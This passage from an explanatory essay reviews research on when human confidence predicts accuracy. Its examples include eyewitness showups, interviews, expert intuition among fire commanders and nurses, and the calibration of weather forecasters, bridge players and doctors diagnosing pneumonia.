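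In *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, Moore, Zwemer and colleagues (2025) tested 842 children and 213 adults with a more realistic crime. Wearing virtual reality headsets, participants seemed to be sitting in a park when two men approached a woman and stole her bags. The men were in view for either 6 or 34 seconds. Each participant then looked at a separate lineup for each thief, but only one of the two lineups included the thief it was for. The researchers followed the rules for a fair lineup. Children showed how sure they were on a four-point emoji scale.

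When children chose a suspect and said they were "very sure", they were right about 56% of the time. Those aged 9 to 13 were right about 70% of the time, although this figure is based on only six correct identifications. Children aged 5 to 8 said they were "very sure" on about a third of the lineups, but when they picked a suspect with that much confidence, their accuracy was close to chance.

The adults were "very sure" of only eight of their choices, and all eight were wrong. Eight choices are too few to plot how accuracy changed with confidence. The small number fits Wixted and Mickes's claim that adults with weak memories seldom feel certain, but it doesn't show that those who do feel certain are likely to be right. The result for young children is harder to reconcile with Wixted and Mickes's account, because the children often felt sure when they had little reason to.

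Everyone's memory was unusually poor in this experiment, possibly because the headset's picture was less sharp than normal vision, or because they had to watch two thieves and a victim at once. Children have done better when they had a good view. In a 2021 study by Winsor and colleagues, highly confident children who picked a suspect were right 87% of the time at ages 4 to 6 and 97% at ages 10 to 17.

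### A single suspect

Police often show the witness one person instead of a lineup, usually near the scene and soon after the crime. More than 60% of American police agencies use these "showups". The witness can tell whom the police suspect, and there are no fillers (people known to be innocent), so a witness who guesses can only pick the suspect. Mickes, Amendola and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence still predicts accuracy in showups in *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups*.

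At a science festival in Bristol, 229 visitors each looked at an actor for ten seconds. About five minutes later, they saw either the same actor or another of the same sex and race, in different clothes. All 72 people who said this was "definitely" the same person were right, compared with 28 of the 35 who said "probably". Of those who were sure it was someone else, 92% were right. The conditions were easy, with a clear view from 12 feet, a short delay and none of the stress of a crime.

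The researchers also studied 153 showups from police files in Denver and Hartford, Connecticut. Two retired prosecutors rated the strength of the other evidence against each suspect, which served as a rough measure of guilt. The correlation between these ratings and the witnesses' confidence was 0.56. The table leaves out 11 cases with middling evidence.

| Witness's answer | Strong evidence | Weak evidence | Share with strong evidence |
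|---|---|---|---|
| Not the person | 4 | 13 | 24% |
| Possibly | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Probably | 35 | 1 | 97% |
| Definitely | 72 | 7 | 91% |

A suspect whom the witness called "definitely" the culprit was therefore probably guilty. But much of that 91% comes from the base rate, because the other evidence was strong in 81% of all these cases. Witnesses said "definitely" about 63% of the suspects with strong evidence against them and 26% of those with weak evidence. On these figures, hearing "definitely" multiplies the odds of guilt by only about 2.4, compared with about 32 for a high-confidence identification from a fair lineup. If half of all suspects were guilty, witnesses who said "definitely" would be right about 71% of the time.

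That estimate is rough because weak evidence does not prove innocence. If some of the seven suspects in the bottom row were guilty, the estimate understates the value of certainty. It could also overstate that value, because the prosecutors' files included how each case ended. A confident witness may have influenced the outcome and, through it, the prosecutors' ratings.

The way police present a suspect can also make an eyewitness's certainty a less reliable sign of accuracy. Mickes and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the suspect stood beside a police officer with his hands held as if handcuffed. Half the people who wrongly identified him did so with high confidence.

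## Army interviewers and fire commanders

In the mid-1950s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman served in a research unit of the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. He watched them in field tests, interviewed them, and felt he knew them well enough to predict how each would do in training and later in combat. The training school's results showed that the assessments had predicted almost nothing, yet Kahneman felt just as sure about the next candidates. He later called this kind of unjustified confidence the illusion of validity.

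About thirty years later another psychologist, Gary Klein, studied the commanders of firefighting companies and was impressed. They made good decisions under great time pressure, and could sense how flames would spread or that a house was about to collapse. Klein and Kahneman then spent several years working out when a professional's intuition can be trusted. They had expected to disagree, but *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that they agreed on most points.

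Kahneman published this story from memory nearly fifty years after the events, and he gives no figures for how sure he was of each candidate. The school's results may also have made the assessments look worse than they were, because the school could only report on candidates whom the army had accepted, and they differed less from one another than the whole group of applicants did. Psychologists measure an assessment's validity by its correlation with the later outcome, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). If the army accepted the better-rated half, a validity of 0.4 among all applicants would shrink to about 0.25 among the accepted ones.

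### Predicting by resemblance

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, proposed that people feel such confidence because they often predict whichever outcome most resembles what they know about the case. This mental shortcut, the representativeness heuristic, often works, but it leaves out how common each outcome is and how reliable the evidence is.

In one experiment, participants read about Tom W., an intelligent but uncreative student who liked order and corny puns and had little sympathy for other people. One group ranked nine fields of graduate study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another group, 114 graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely he was to be studying them. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to be in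 computer science than in the humanities or education, although a third group had estimated that the humanities and education had about three times as many students as computer science.

The psychology students relied on the description even though they knew it came from a personality test taken at school and had a low opinion of such evidence. When asked how often such tests would lead to a correct first guess among the nine fields, they typically said 23%.

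In another experiment, researchers told people the base rate. Some learned that a set of 100 men contained 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and others learned the reverse. They then read short descriptions of five of the men, including Dick, a married man of 30 who was able, motivated and popular with his colleagues. The description gives no clue to his profession, so the chance that he was an engineer should have been 30% in one group and 70% in the other, but the typical answer in both was 50%. When the researchers then asked about a man without describing him, people correctly answered 30% or 70%.

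### How much an impression is worth

A candidate who impresses an interviewer more than 98% of other candidates do is about two standard deviations above average. The best prediction of his later performance, on the same scale, is

prediction = validity × impression.

If the validity is 0.2, a candidate who seemed 2 standard deviations above average in the interview should be predicted to perform only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 standard deviations above average, which is better than about 66% of candidates. He has about a 5% chance of performing as far above average as he seemed to in the interview, compared with 2% for a candidate picked at random. The prediction has to be this modest because, with a validity this low, most of what makes an impression outstanding has nothing to do with later performance. The candidate may have been rested, charming, or lucky in the questions he was asked.

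People who predict by resemblance expect an impressive candidate to become an outstanding officer, without adjusting for how well such impressions predict performance. Kahneman and Tversky found this among experienced members of the Israeli army's officer selection board, who predicted the final grades of more than 200 candidates at officer school. Their predictions were as spread out as the actual grades, except that they predicted too few failures. The officers knew from research that the validity of their predictions was only about 0.2 to 0.4. That was higher than Kahneman remembered for his own assessments, but too low to justify predictions that varied as much as the grades.

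The next table shows how much error this mistake adds. It gives the average squared error of three ways of predicting, as a multiple of the error from predicting the average grade for everyone.

| Validity | Average grade for everyone | Impression taken at face value | Impression multiplied by validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.96 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.36 |

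When impressions correlate with later performance at 0.4 or less, someone who takes them at face value makes larger errors than someone who never meets the candidates. The impressions still contain some information, since the better-rated candidates do somewhat better on average. The officers were like the weather forecaster whose "90%" forecasts came true 60% of the time, and anyone who knew their record could have corrected their predictions.

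People make some allowance when the evidence clearly has little to do with the outcome. When Kahneman and Tversky asked people to predict students' grades from scores on a test of humour, the predictions were more cautious, though not cautious enough. But scores on a test of "mental concentration" led to predictions as extreme as if the scores had been grades, even though the researchers had explained that the scores varied with sleep and mood. Concentration sounds like academic ability, so a high score on the test resembles a high grade.

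### Coherent stories and small samples

Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people feel confident in a prediction when the evidence clearly resembles one outcome more than the others, which happens most easily when all the evidence is consistent. For example, people are more confident that a student will average a B if her grades so far are two Bs than if they are an A and a C.

Predictions based on two tests can be less accurate when the tests agree closely. Suppose each test has a validity of 0.4. If their scores are unrelated, the best combination of the two has a validity of 0.57. If their scores have a correlation of 0.8, the second test adds little new information, and the combined validity is only 0.42. Yet people who predicted grades from both kinds of test pairs were more confident when the two tests were closely related.

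More information can also raise people's confidence without making them much more accurate. In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people, including eight clinical psychologists, a real patient's case history in four instalments. After each one, they answered the same 25 questions about the patient's personality and behaviour, each with five possible answers. From the first instalment to the last, their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%, while their accuracy rose from 26% to 28%, compared with 20% for random guessing. Oskamp used only one patient, and another might have been easier to judge, but his participants didn't realise that the extra information was barely helping them.

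In 1992, Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky offered a related explanation. They argued that people's confidence depends too much on the strength of evidence and too little on its weight. Strength is how extreme the evidence is, and weight is how much of it there is or how reliable it is. A glowing reference from someone who hardly knows the applicant has high strength and low weight.

Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, included an early draft of this work. Sixteen students imagined spinning a coin that they knew would land on one side 60% of the time, without knowing which side. They saw various results and judged how likely it was that the coin favoured heads. Each head multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so

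odds in favour of heads = 1.5^(heads − tails).

Four heads in five spins and ten heads in seventeen both give three more heads than tails, so the odds in both cases are 3.4 to 1, a probability of 77%.

| Heads | Tails | Correct probability | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 77% | 85% |
| 4 | 1 | 77% | 80% |
| 6 | 3 | 77% | 67% |
| 10 | 7 | 77% | 59.5% |
| 5 | 0 | 88% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 2 | 88% | 77% |
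| 11 | 6 | 88% | 64.5% |
| 19 | 14 | 88% | 60% |

The students were slightly too confident in small, lopsided samples and far too cautious about large, balanced ones. The share of heads influenced their answers nearly six times as much as the number of spins, when the two should have counted equally. The study had only 16 students, but the pattern is very regular.

An interview is a small sample of someone's behaviour, but it can leave a vivid impression. In another of Griffin and Tversky's experiments, students talked to a stranger for five minutes and then predicted whether the stranger would cooperate or compete in a series of games for money. Their average confidence was 83%, but only 68% of their predictions were right. They had far more evidence about their own choices, which they predicted with 84% confidence and 81% accuracy. People can also be too cautious when predicting their own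 choices. Griffin and Tversky asked 24 colleagues with two job offers which one they would take. Their average confidence was 66%, but 23 of the 24 took the job they had thought more likely.

### Interviews with random answers

In 1979 a change in the law forced a medical school in Houston to admit 50 more students late in the admissions season. It took them from applicants it had rejected largely because of unstructured interviews, in which interviewers ask whatever they like. By the end of their first year after graduation, these students had done as well as the others in their studies, clinical work and the honours they earned.

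*Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) retells this case and then tests why people still trust such interviews. The researchers asked 76 students to each interview another student for 20 minutes and predict that student's grades for one semester. The interviewers also learned the student's earlier grades, which the researchers told them were the best statistical guide. Most interviewers also predicted the grades of someone they had not interviewed.

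Some interviewers could ask only questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no. In one group, the interviewee secretly began answering at random halfway through. The interviewee looked at the first letters of the last two words of each question, and said yes if both came from the same half of the alphabet and no otherwise. No interview broke down. Interviewers who got random answers rated the usefulness of the information at 3.31 out of 4, compared with 3.00 for those who got truthful answers to the same kind of question. Chance could explain the difference, but there was no sign that interviewers found random answers less informative.

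In a second experiment, 64 students watched recorded interviews instead of conducting them, and the random interviews used random answers from start to finish. These students also rated the random and truthful interviews as about equally useful. The next table shows how closely each kind of prediction followed the real grades.

| Basis of prediction | Correlation, conducted interviews | Correlation, watched interviews |
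|---|---|---|
| Earlier grades alone | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| People's predictions without an interview | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| People's predictions with an interview | 0.31 | 0.28 |

Conducting an interview made predictions worse, apparently because interviewers paid less attention to the earlier grades. Watching one made no clear difference. These figures come from only seven sets of grades in the first experiment and eight in the second, so a few unusual interviewees could have changed the results substantially. Random answers felt useful in both experiments, and that finding depends less on who the interviewees were. When the researchers described the procedure to 169 other students, 57% said they would rather have a random interview than none.

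Dana and colleagues also give an example of how interviewers turn whatever they see into a story. A panel offered a woman a job partly because she had stayed composed after arriving 25 minutes late. In fact she had the wrong time and thought she was early. The panel never asked about her lateness, and could as easily have decided that she was arrogant.

Experienced recruiters have a similar problem. In a study by Edgar Kausel and colleagues, reported in *Scientific American*, hiring managers tried to pick the better of two real airline employees from their test scores. Those who also saw interview scores were more overconfident. In a 2017 *New York Times* article, Dana recommended asking every candidate the same questions, which makes interviews more consistent and somewhat more predictive. In 2022, Paul Sackett and his colleagues estimated the validity of unstructured job interviews at 0.19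 and structured ones at 0.42.

### Recognising a pattern

Klein and his colleagues found that fire commanders usually thought of only one plan. The researchers had expected them to compare two, since there was no time to consider more. When a commander recognised the kind of fire he was facing, a plan came to mind. He imagined carrying it out, and if he foresaw a problem, he changed the plan or moved on to the next one that occurred to him. Klein called this a recognition-primed decision. It works if the first plan is usually good, and the commanders had spent more than ten years fighting, imagining and talking about fires.

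Kahneman and Klein adopt the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's account of such intuition. A cue in the situation brings back information from memory, and that information supplies the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," Simon wrote. Most people can tell from a friend's voice on the phone that he is tired, but would find it hard to say how. A commander's sense that a floor is unsafe could work the same way.

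The best evidence that such cues exist comes from a 1993 study by Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter of nurses in an intensive care unit for newborn babies. The nurses could detect a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. The researchers took them through particular cases in detail and drew up a list of signs. Some had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which became part of a training programme.

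Later research with monitors supports the idea that infections produce early warning signs. *Clinical correlates of a high cardiorespiratory risk score for very low birth weight infants* describes a computer model that looks for abnormal patterns in a baby's heart rate and blood oxygen. The model would score a period just before a confirmed bloodstream infection higher than a period without one about 80% of the time. The warning is far from perfect, because premature babies often show the same signs for other reasons (*A machine learning system enables just-in-time risk-stratified sepsis evaluations in the neonatal intensive care unit*).

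### Why nobody can score these hunches

Klein and other researchers in his field mostly rely on interviews about past incidents in which an expert's judgment mattered. They ask what the expert noticed, expected and did. They usually identify experts by asking colleagues. For example, a commander counts as an expert if firefighters say that a fire would have spread less if that commander had been there.

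These methods can reveal what experts pay attention to, but they can't show how often the experts are right. A calibration score requires a list of all of someone's predictions, how sure they were of each one, and what happened. An interview collects only the predictions that someone remembers, and people tend to remember the ones that came true. Hindsight bias could also make an expert recall a vague unease as a firm expectation. Even the finding that commanders considered a single plan depends on their memory of a few hurried seconds. Colleagues may admire a commander who has merely been lucky, or who gives orders confidently. The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued for years that researchers should measure performance on standard tasks, because people with a reputation for expertise do not always perform better.

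Suppose a nurse senses that something is wrong with 80% of the babies who are about to develop an infection, and with 5% of the others. For very small premature babies, the chance of a bloodstream infection in any 24 hours is about 0.25%. If the nurse makes 10,000 daily checks, 25 will come just before an infection. She will sense 20 of those infections but also raise about 500 false alarms, so her hunches will be right only 4% of the time. They would still be useful, because a baby she worries about is about 15 times as likely as average to be falling ill. But in an interview she could truthfully describe 20 babies whose illness she had sensed early, and a listener might conclude that her hunches were nearly always right.

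Much of the newer research on nurses has the same limitation. *Nurses' Perceptions of Their Non‐Technical Skills in Recognising and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospital Settings*, a systematic review, found eleven papers that describe senior nurses recognising by intuition that a patient was getting worse, but the evidence is nurses' own accounts. In *When caring becomes an art*, a newly graduated nurse remembers noticing a patient's fluttering eyelids and telling her to sit down again, just before she fainted. The nurse was probably right to act, but nobody knows how many patients with fluttering eyelids got up and did not faint.

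A few researchers have recorded hunches before the outcome was known. In *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling in recognition of serious bacterial infections*, doctors who examined feverish children noted whether they felt reassured or had a gut feeling that the child was seriously ill. Reassurance was a useful sign that the child had no serious bacterial infection. Doctors felt alarm more often about children who did have one, but alarm was of limited use for prediction, especially among doctors still in training. Alarm may reflect how bad an illness would be as well as how likely it is.

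Griffin's *Intuitive Judgment and the Evaluation of Evidence* begins with Bertrand Russell's remark that insight, "untested and unsupported, is an insufficient guarantee of truth", though much important truth first comes from it. The nurses' hunches fit this well, because they led researchers to signs of infection that others could check and teach, but the stories don't show how far to trust the next hunch.

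### Where skill can develop

Kahneman and Klein concluded that skilled intuition requires a valid environment, meaning one with stable relationships between observable cues and what happens next. A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses. Public information probably doesn't show that a share price is about to rise, because buyers would already have pushed the price up. Kahneman and Klein put long-range political forecasts in the same class as share prices. A valid environment can still involve a lot of chance. In poker, for example, good players lose many hands but know which bets are favourable.

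To learn the cues, people also need long practice with quick, clear feedback. An officer selector learns how a candidate turned out only months or years later, and never learns how the rejected candidates would have done. A fire commander usually sees within minutes whether the fire is spreading as he expected.

The two conditions help explain why some professions do better than others. In 1992 James Shanteau reviewed studies of experts and found good performance among livestock judges, test pilots, soil judges and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and people who select staff. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein think such uneven skill is normal. An auditor may be good at checking money owed to a company but poor at noticing fraud. A financial analyst may know which firms will sell more but not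 whether their shares are underpriced. Even an experienced fire commander may never have faced a skyscraper fire in which the protection around the steel was already damaged.

Being good at only some parts of a job encourages overconfidence, because people get frequent confirmation on the tasks they do well and little feedback on the rest. Luck can also make people overconfident. In a market with enough traders, some will do well for years by chance and conclude that they are skilled.

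The psychologist Robin Hogarth used the word "wicked" for settings in which people learn the wrong lesson from experience. His best example is a hospital doctor in the early twentieth century who was known for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. The doctor tested his suspicions by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease. His predictions came true, so he would have had an excellent calibration score.

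Kahneman and Tversky describe flying instructors who noticed that trainees usually did worse after praise for an excellent manoeuvre, and concluded that praise was harmful. But regression to the mean would produce this pattern whatever the instructors said. When the researchers described the case to psychology graduate students who had studied regression, none of them thought of it as an explanation.

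Where cues are weak, a simple formula is often more accurate than an expert. A review of 136 comparisons, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, found that formulas were more accurate in 63, experts in 8, and neither was clearly better in the other 65. Kahneman and Klein don't think this shows that experts are inept, since people usually find strong cues with enough practice and feedback. But a formula applies weak cues consistently. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg built a formula to imitate each of 29 clinicians who were diagnosing patients from test scores. The formulas were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, apparently because the formulas were consistent.

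Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that researchers now broadly agree that expertise exists but develops only under conditions that can be specified. These conditions are hard to apply because nobody can directly observe whether an environment contains valid cues. Researchers often infer this from whether anyone predicts well there, but the argument is circular if they then use the same successes to show that the experts deserve trust. Kahneman and Klein accept that the validity of an environment is sometimes hard to determine. Independent evidence of valid cues helps, such as the monitors that detect infections in premature babies.

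### Whether a sound hunch feels different

Kahneman and Klein also claim that people cannot tell by feel whether an intuition comes from skill or from a rough mental shortcut. In an interview quoted in Farnam Street's *Confidence and Validity*, Kahneman compares an intuition to a painting that may be a forgery. Asking where the painting came from helps more than looking harder at it. He says one should likewise ask whether the field is regular enough to learn and whether the person had good feedback, and ignore how pleased people are with their own intuitions.

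The claim is too strong if taken literally. Peirce and Jastrow were right more often when they felt surer. So were people who solved word puzzles with an "Aha!" and witnesses who picked a suspect from a fair lineup. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* summarises research on the subject as showing that most people are somewhat overconfident but can detect their own errors.

This is true even of one of Kahneman and Klein's own examples. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Between 50% and 90% of students get it wrong, depending on the university. In 2013 Wim De Neys and his colleagues found that people who answered "10 cents" were less confident than they were on a similar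 problem without the trap. They had some sense that something was wrong, but not enough to change their answer.

Dana and colleagues found a similar weak signal. They told the students who had watched recordings that half the interviews were random, and asked which kind each had seen. Sixteen students said "random", and 13 were right. Of the 48 who said "truthful", only 29 were right. Students who suspected a random interview were usually right, but most of those who had watched one suspected nothing, even after the warning.

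The claim is more convincing about different tasks than about different answers to the same task. Kahneman felt as sure of his officer candidates as a nurse might feel about a sick baby, and he could not have known from that feeling that his cues were worthless. Within one task, the answers people feel surer of may well be more accurate. But someone who has only ever judged candidates by interview cannot tell from that feeling alone whether "very sure" means right nine times in ten or hardly more often than chance.

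Kahneman and Klein allow one exception, suggesting that real experts often recognise when a case fits no familiar pattern, as when a physician realises that a patient's symptoms match none of the usual diseases. Klein also had the impression that engineers, weather forecasters and logistics specialists refuse to give opinions outside their field, perhaps because they suffer directly when they are wrong. If so, doubt from a skilled person is informative, unlike certainty from an unskilled one. Weather forecasters write down probabilities every day before they learn the outcome, but few people in the other professions do, so for those professions this remains an impression.

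## Weather forecasters, bridge players and chess players

A weather forecaster knows by evening whether the morning's forecast was right. Bridge players find out within minutes whether a hand has succeeded, and tournament chess players have published ratings of their strength. All of them get the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein considered necessary for skilled intuition. Weather forecasters' confidence mostly matches how often they are right, as does expert bridge players' confidence when they judge a single hand. But most chess players think they are better than their results show, even after many years of tournaments.

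### The chance of rain

In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer for Western Australia, reported on 1,951 weather predictions, each graded by how confident he was. According to Lichtenstein and colleagues, 98.5% of the predictions he had called "almost certain to be verified" came true, as did 93.8% of those with "normal probability" and 78.7% of the "doubtful" ones. The predictions he was more confident in came true more often, but most listeners would have taken "doubtful" to mean a lower chance than 78.7%.

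A percentage avoids that problem. In 1965 the US National Weather Service began including the probability of rain in its forecasts nationwide. *Probability forecasting in meteorology* (Murphy and Winkler, 1984) describes meteorology as the only field with very large sets of probability forecasts that researchers have evaluated in detail. Allan Murphy, who had worked out how to split the Brier score into components, and the statistician Robert Winkler spent years on these evaluations. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), they concluded that forecasters can give reliable probabilities. The records that Lichtenstein and colleagues had collected a year earlier were more mixed.

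| Forecasts | Number | Stated probabilities compared with what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, Salt Lake City, 1951 | 1,095 | Too high over most of the range |
| Wind, cloud, rain and other events, 1958 | 12,635 | Fairly close |
| Rain, 1962 | 4,138 | Low ones too low, high ones too high |
| Rain, Hartford, 1968 | 6,110 | Too high, too low or very close, depending on what counted as rain |
| Rain, whole country, 1967–68, next period | Over 16,800 | Off by 3 percentage points on average |
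| Rain, whole country, 1967–68, two periods later | Over 16,800 | Off by 5 points on average |
| Rain, Great Falls and Seattle, 1974 | 7,188 | Too high |
| Next day's high temperature, 1974 | 241 | Too high |

The nationwide forecasts are the best evidence because forecasters made them as part of their ordinary work. For periods further ahead, the forecasters had poorer information, so they used high probabilities less often, which kept their average error small.

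Murphy thought the nationwide results were better than the others because forecasters had gained experience with probabilities over the years, and because some of the other studies were experiments or concerned events for which forecasters did not normally give probabilities. In the temperature study, for example, two forecasters gave a middle estimate of the next day's high, then the probability that the true figure would fall within a range of 5°F or 9°F around it. They overestimated that probability at every level, which is overprecision. Two people are too few to say much about the profession, but good calibration on rain evidently doesn't guarantee good calibration on other forecasts.

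The errors in the rain forecasts are mostly overestimates of the chance of rain. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that forecasters were hedging, since people complain less about carrying an umbrella on a dry day than about getting wet without one.

The Hartford forecasts show why the event needs an exact definition. Nobody had made it clear whether "precipitation" included a trace, meaning less than a hundredth of an inch. Six-hour forecasts were too high if traces didn't count, and twelve-hour forecasts were too low if they did. The definition also needs to specify the place. Winkler and Murphy (1975), in *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, treated point and area forecasts separately. A forecaster who confused the two could never learn from rain gauge readings. If showers are certain to cross a county but will wet only 30% of it, the chance of rain somewhere in the county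 is 100%, while the chance at a typical house is 30%.

Forecasters also usually see a computer's statistical forecast before they issue their own, so their record doesn't measure unaided human judgment. The forecasters in Great Falls and Seattle gave one probability before they saw the computer's output and another afterwards, but the published curve combines the two. Cooke had no computer, and his predictions were still more accurate when he was more confident, so forecasters can tell safer predictions from riskier ones without this help, though they may well need it to get within 3 percentage points.

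### When the weather is harder to learn from

Bickel, Floehr and Kim summarise an earlier analysis of about 169,000 rain forecasts that The Weather Channel made between 2004 and 2006. These forecasts, too, were less reliable the further ahead they looked, though those for less than three days ahead were relatively well calibrated. Company policy was partly responsible for the errors. For instance, The Weather Channel avoided giving a 50% chance of rain, so a forecaster who thought the chances were even had to publish some other number.

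Calibration is harder for rare, dangerous weather because feedback comes so slowly. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on a hundred days when the right figure is 15%. It will rain on about 15 of them. If 30% were right, so few wet days would occur less than once in a thousand such runs, so the mistake is obvious within a season or two. Now suppose the forecaster gives a 2% chance of a tornado on a hundred days when the right figure is 1%. That forecast is also double the right figure, but the hundred days will probably bring one tornado or none, and even if 2% were right, there would be a 13% chance of none. The mistake could take decades to notice. The forecaster also has a stronger reason to hedge than with rain, since a missed tornado can kill people.

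### Practising with a score

The weather records can't prove that feedback causes good calibration, because forecasters differ from other people in many ways and weren't assigned to the job at random. Training experiments are better evidence on this point.

In 1958 the psychologists Adams and Adams asked people whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and how sure they were. After each of five sessions, 14 of the participants saw their own calibration curve. According to Lichtenstein and colleagues, 13 of the 14 were better calibrated on the fifth day than on the first, and the average gap between their confidence and their accuracy fell by 48%. Six others saw only a count of their answers, without learning how many were right, and their average gap grew by 36%.

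Stuart Oskamp's 1962 experiment compared two ways of closing the gap between confidence and accuracy. Students used personality-test profiles to judge whether men in a veterans' hospital were there for psychiatric or medical reasons. Half the students then learned some simple rules for telling the profiles apart and heard which of their answers were right. Their accuracy rose from 67% to 73%, while their average confidence stayed at 78%. The other half saw their calibration curves and discussed how to improve them. Their average confidence fell from 78% to 74%, while their accuracy stayed at 68%.

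Such training doesn't carry over reliably to other tasks. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, found modest improvement on several related tasks and none on two others. About a third of their participants already used probabilities quite well on some tasks before the training. A meteorologist who has spent years forecasting rain may therefore be no better than other people at guessing how long a building project will take.

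### Will the contract be made?

In bridge, two pairs of players first hold an auction, which ends with one pair promising to win at least a certain number of tricks. This promise is called the contract, and the other pair tries to stop them from fulfilling it. In 1987 the psychologist Gideon Keren asked players after the auction how likely the contract was to succeed. Expert players were almost perfectly calibrated, and amateurs were overconfident.

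Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022) explain in *Calibration and incentives* that bridge players rarely put an explicit number on their chances and never say one aloud before the hand is over. But the scoring penalises bad estimates. Bidding for a contract is usually worthwhile only if it is likely enough to succeed, so a player who is too hopeful keeps losing points on contracts that fail. Experts may learn from the score what people in a laboratory learn from a calibration curve. Alternatively, people who judge their chances well may be the ones who become experts, and Keren's comparison cannot rule that out.

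Krawczyk and Wilamowski repeated the study with 190 amateurs at four tournaments in Warsaw. The players wrote down 2,318 predictions, giving contracts an average 69% chance of success. Contracts they considered certain or almost certain succeeded only about 75% of the time, and those they considered impossible or very unlikely succeeded about 40% of the time. The predictions were somewhat informative but far too extreme. Random errors in writing down probabilities would produce some of this pattern, as they can with quiz answers.

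Wishful thinking doesn't seem to be the cause. The declarer and the dummy want the contract to succeed and the defenders want it to fail, yet both sides' predictions were similar on average. Declarers also control the play, so if people overrate their own skill, declarers should have been more optimistic than dummies, but there was no clear difference. Krawczyk and Wilamowski suggest that declarers may lower their forecasts to avoid the embarrassment of failing at something they had called easy.

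Paying for accuracy made no difference, but the payment was tiny. At two of the tournaments, each with about 40 players, three randomly chosen players received up to 200 zlotys each (about €46), depending on their average Brier score. If the prize fell evenly as the score got worse, improving from 0.25 to 0.20 would have added 10 zlotys to a prize that a player had about an 8% chance of receiving, a gain worth less than 20 euro cents on average. The players had also heard few details of the scoring. The 2,318 predictions are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because tournament tables normally play the same deals. Each player played 27, so the predictions probably concern little more than a hundred different hands, and many players could have misjudged the same deceptive hand.

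### Doctors who suspected pneumonia

Physicians make predictions every day and care whether they are right. In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (1981, reprinted 2009), Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead found that doctors at an outpatient clinic greatly overestimated their patients' chances of having pneumonia. Later accounts give different figures. *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (Santos Pinto and de la Rosa, 2022) reports that doctors were right 20% of the time when they were 88% confident. According to a book quoted in The Behavioral Scientist's *Who's more accurate*, only about 15% of patients had pneumonia when doctors put the chance at 90%. In both accounts, the error is several times larger than any in the rain forecasts.

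The doctors' judgments reflected how much the presence or absence of each symptom mattered, and they seemed to take account of how common pneumonia was. The doctors were better at separating likely cases from unlikely ones than at estimating the probability of pneumonia.

Poor feedback is one possible explanation. Doctors at an outpatient clinic relied on chest X-rays to diagnose pneumonia but did not X-ray every patient who had it. They therefore learned which signs went with pneumonia mainly from the patients they had chosen to X-ray, and came to rely on signs that predicted the disease less well than others available to them. Feedback may be poor elsewhere too. More recent interviews with emergency clinicians about pneumonia suggested that they follow up their own diagnoses in a fragmented and inconsistent way.

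But missing X-rays don't easily explain why confidence was so high. In *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, Christensen-Szalanski found that doctors were more likely to order an X-ray when they thought pneumonia more probable. So they were most likely to see results for the patients they felt surest had pneumonia, and most of those results should have proved them wrong. Perhaps the doctors didn't think of these as failed predictions. A doctor who hasn't written down "88%" can treat a clear X-ray as good news for the patient and forget how sure they had been.

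The other common explanation is that missing a case of pneumonia is far worse than treating a healthy patient. This is a good reason to treat people who probably don't have the disease, but not to believe they have it. If missing a case is nine times as bad as treating someone needlessly, the doctor should treat anyone with more than a 10% chance of pneumonia. A doctor who raises the estimate to be safe and also treats at a low threshold counts the same danger twice. Most of the doctors in Christensen-Szalanski's study did seem to have a threshold above which they acted as though the patient had the disease, though it varied widely between doctors.

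Skill and caution are hard to separate. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2019) found that radiologists differ greatly in how often they diagnose pneumonia, and that differences in skill account for a large part of this variation. A radiologist who makes many diagnoses may be more worried about missing a case, less able to read the image, or both.

Doctors may also give too little weight to normal findings. *Physicians' Misunderstanding of Normal Findings* (1983) showed that, in patients with a cough, normal signs and symptoms helped to predict whether an X-ray would show pneumonia, even after the abnormal ones were taken into account. A doctor who notices a fever but gives too little weight to clear breathing will overestimate the chance of pneumonia, much as people judging a moving pattern underrate the evidence against their choice. But the doctors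 in the 1981 study seemed to take absent symptoms into account, so this is probably at most part of the explanation.

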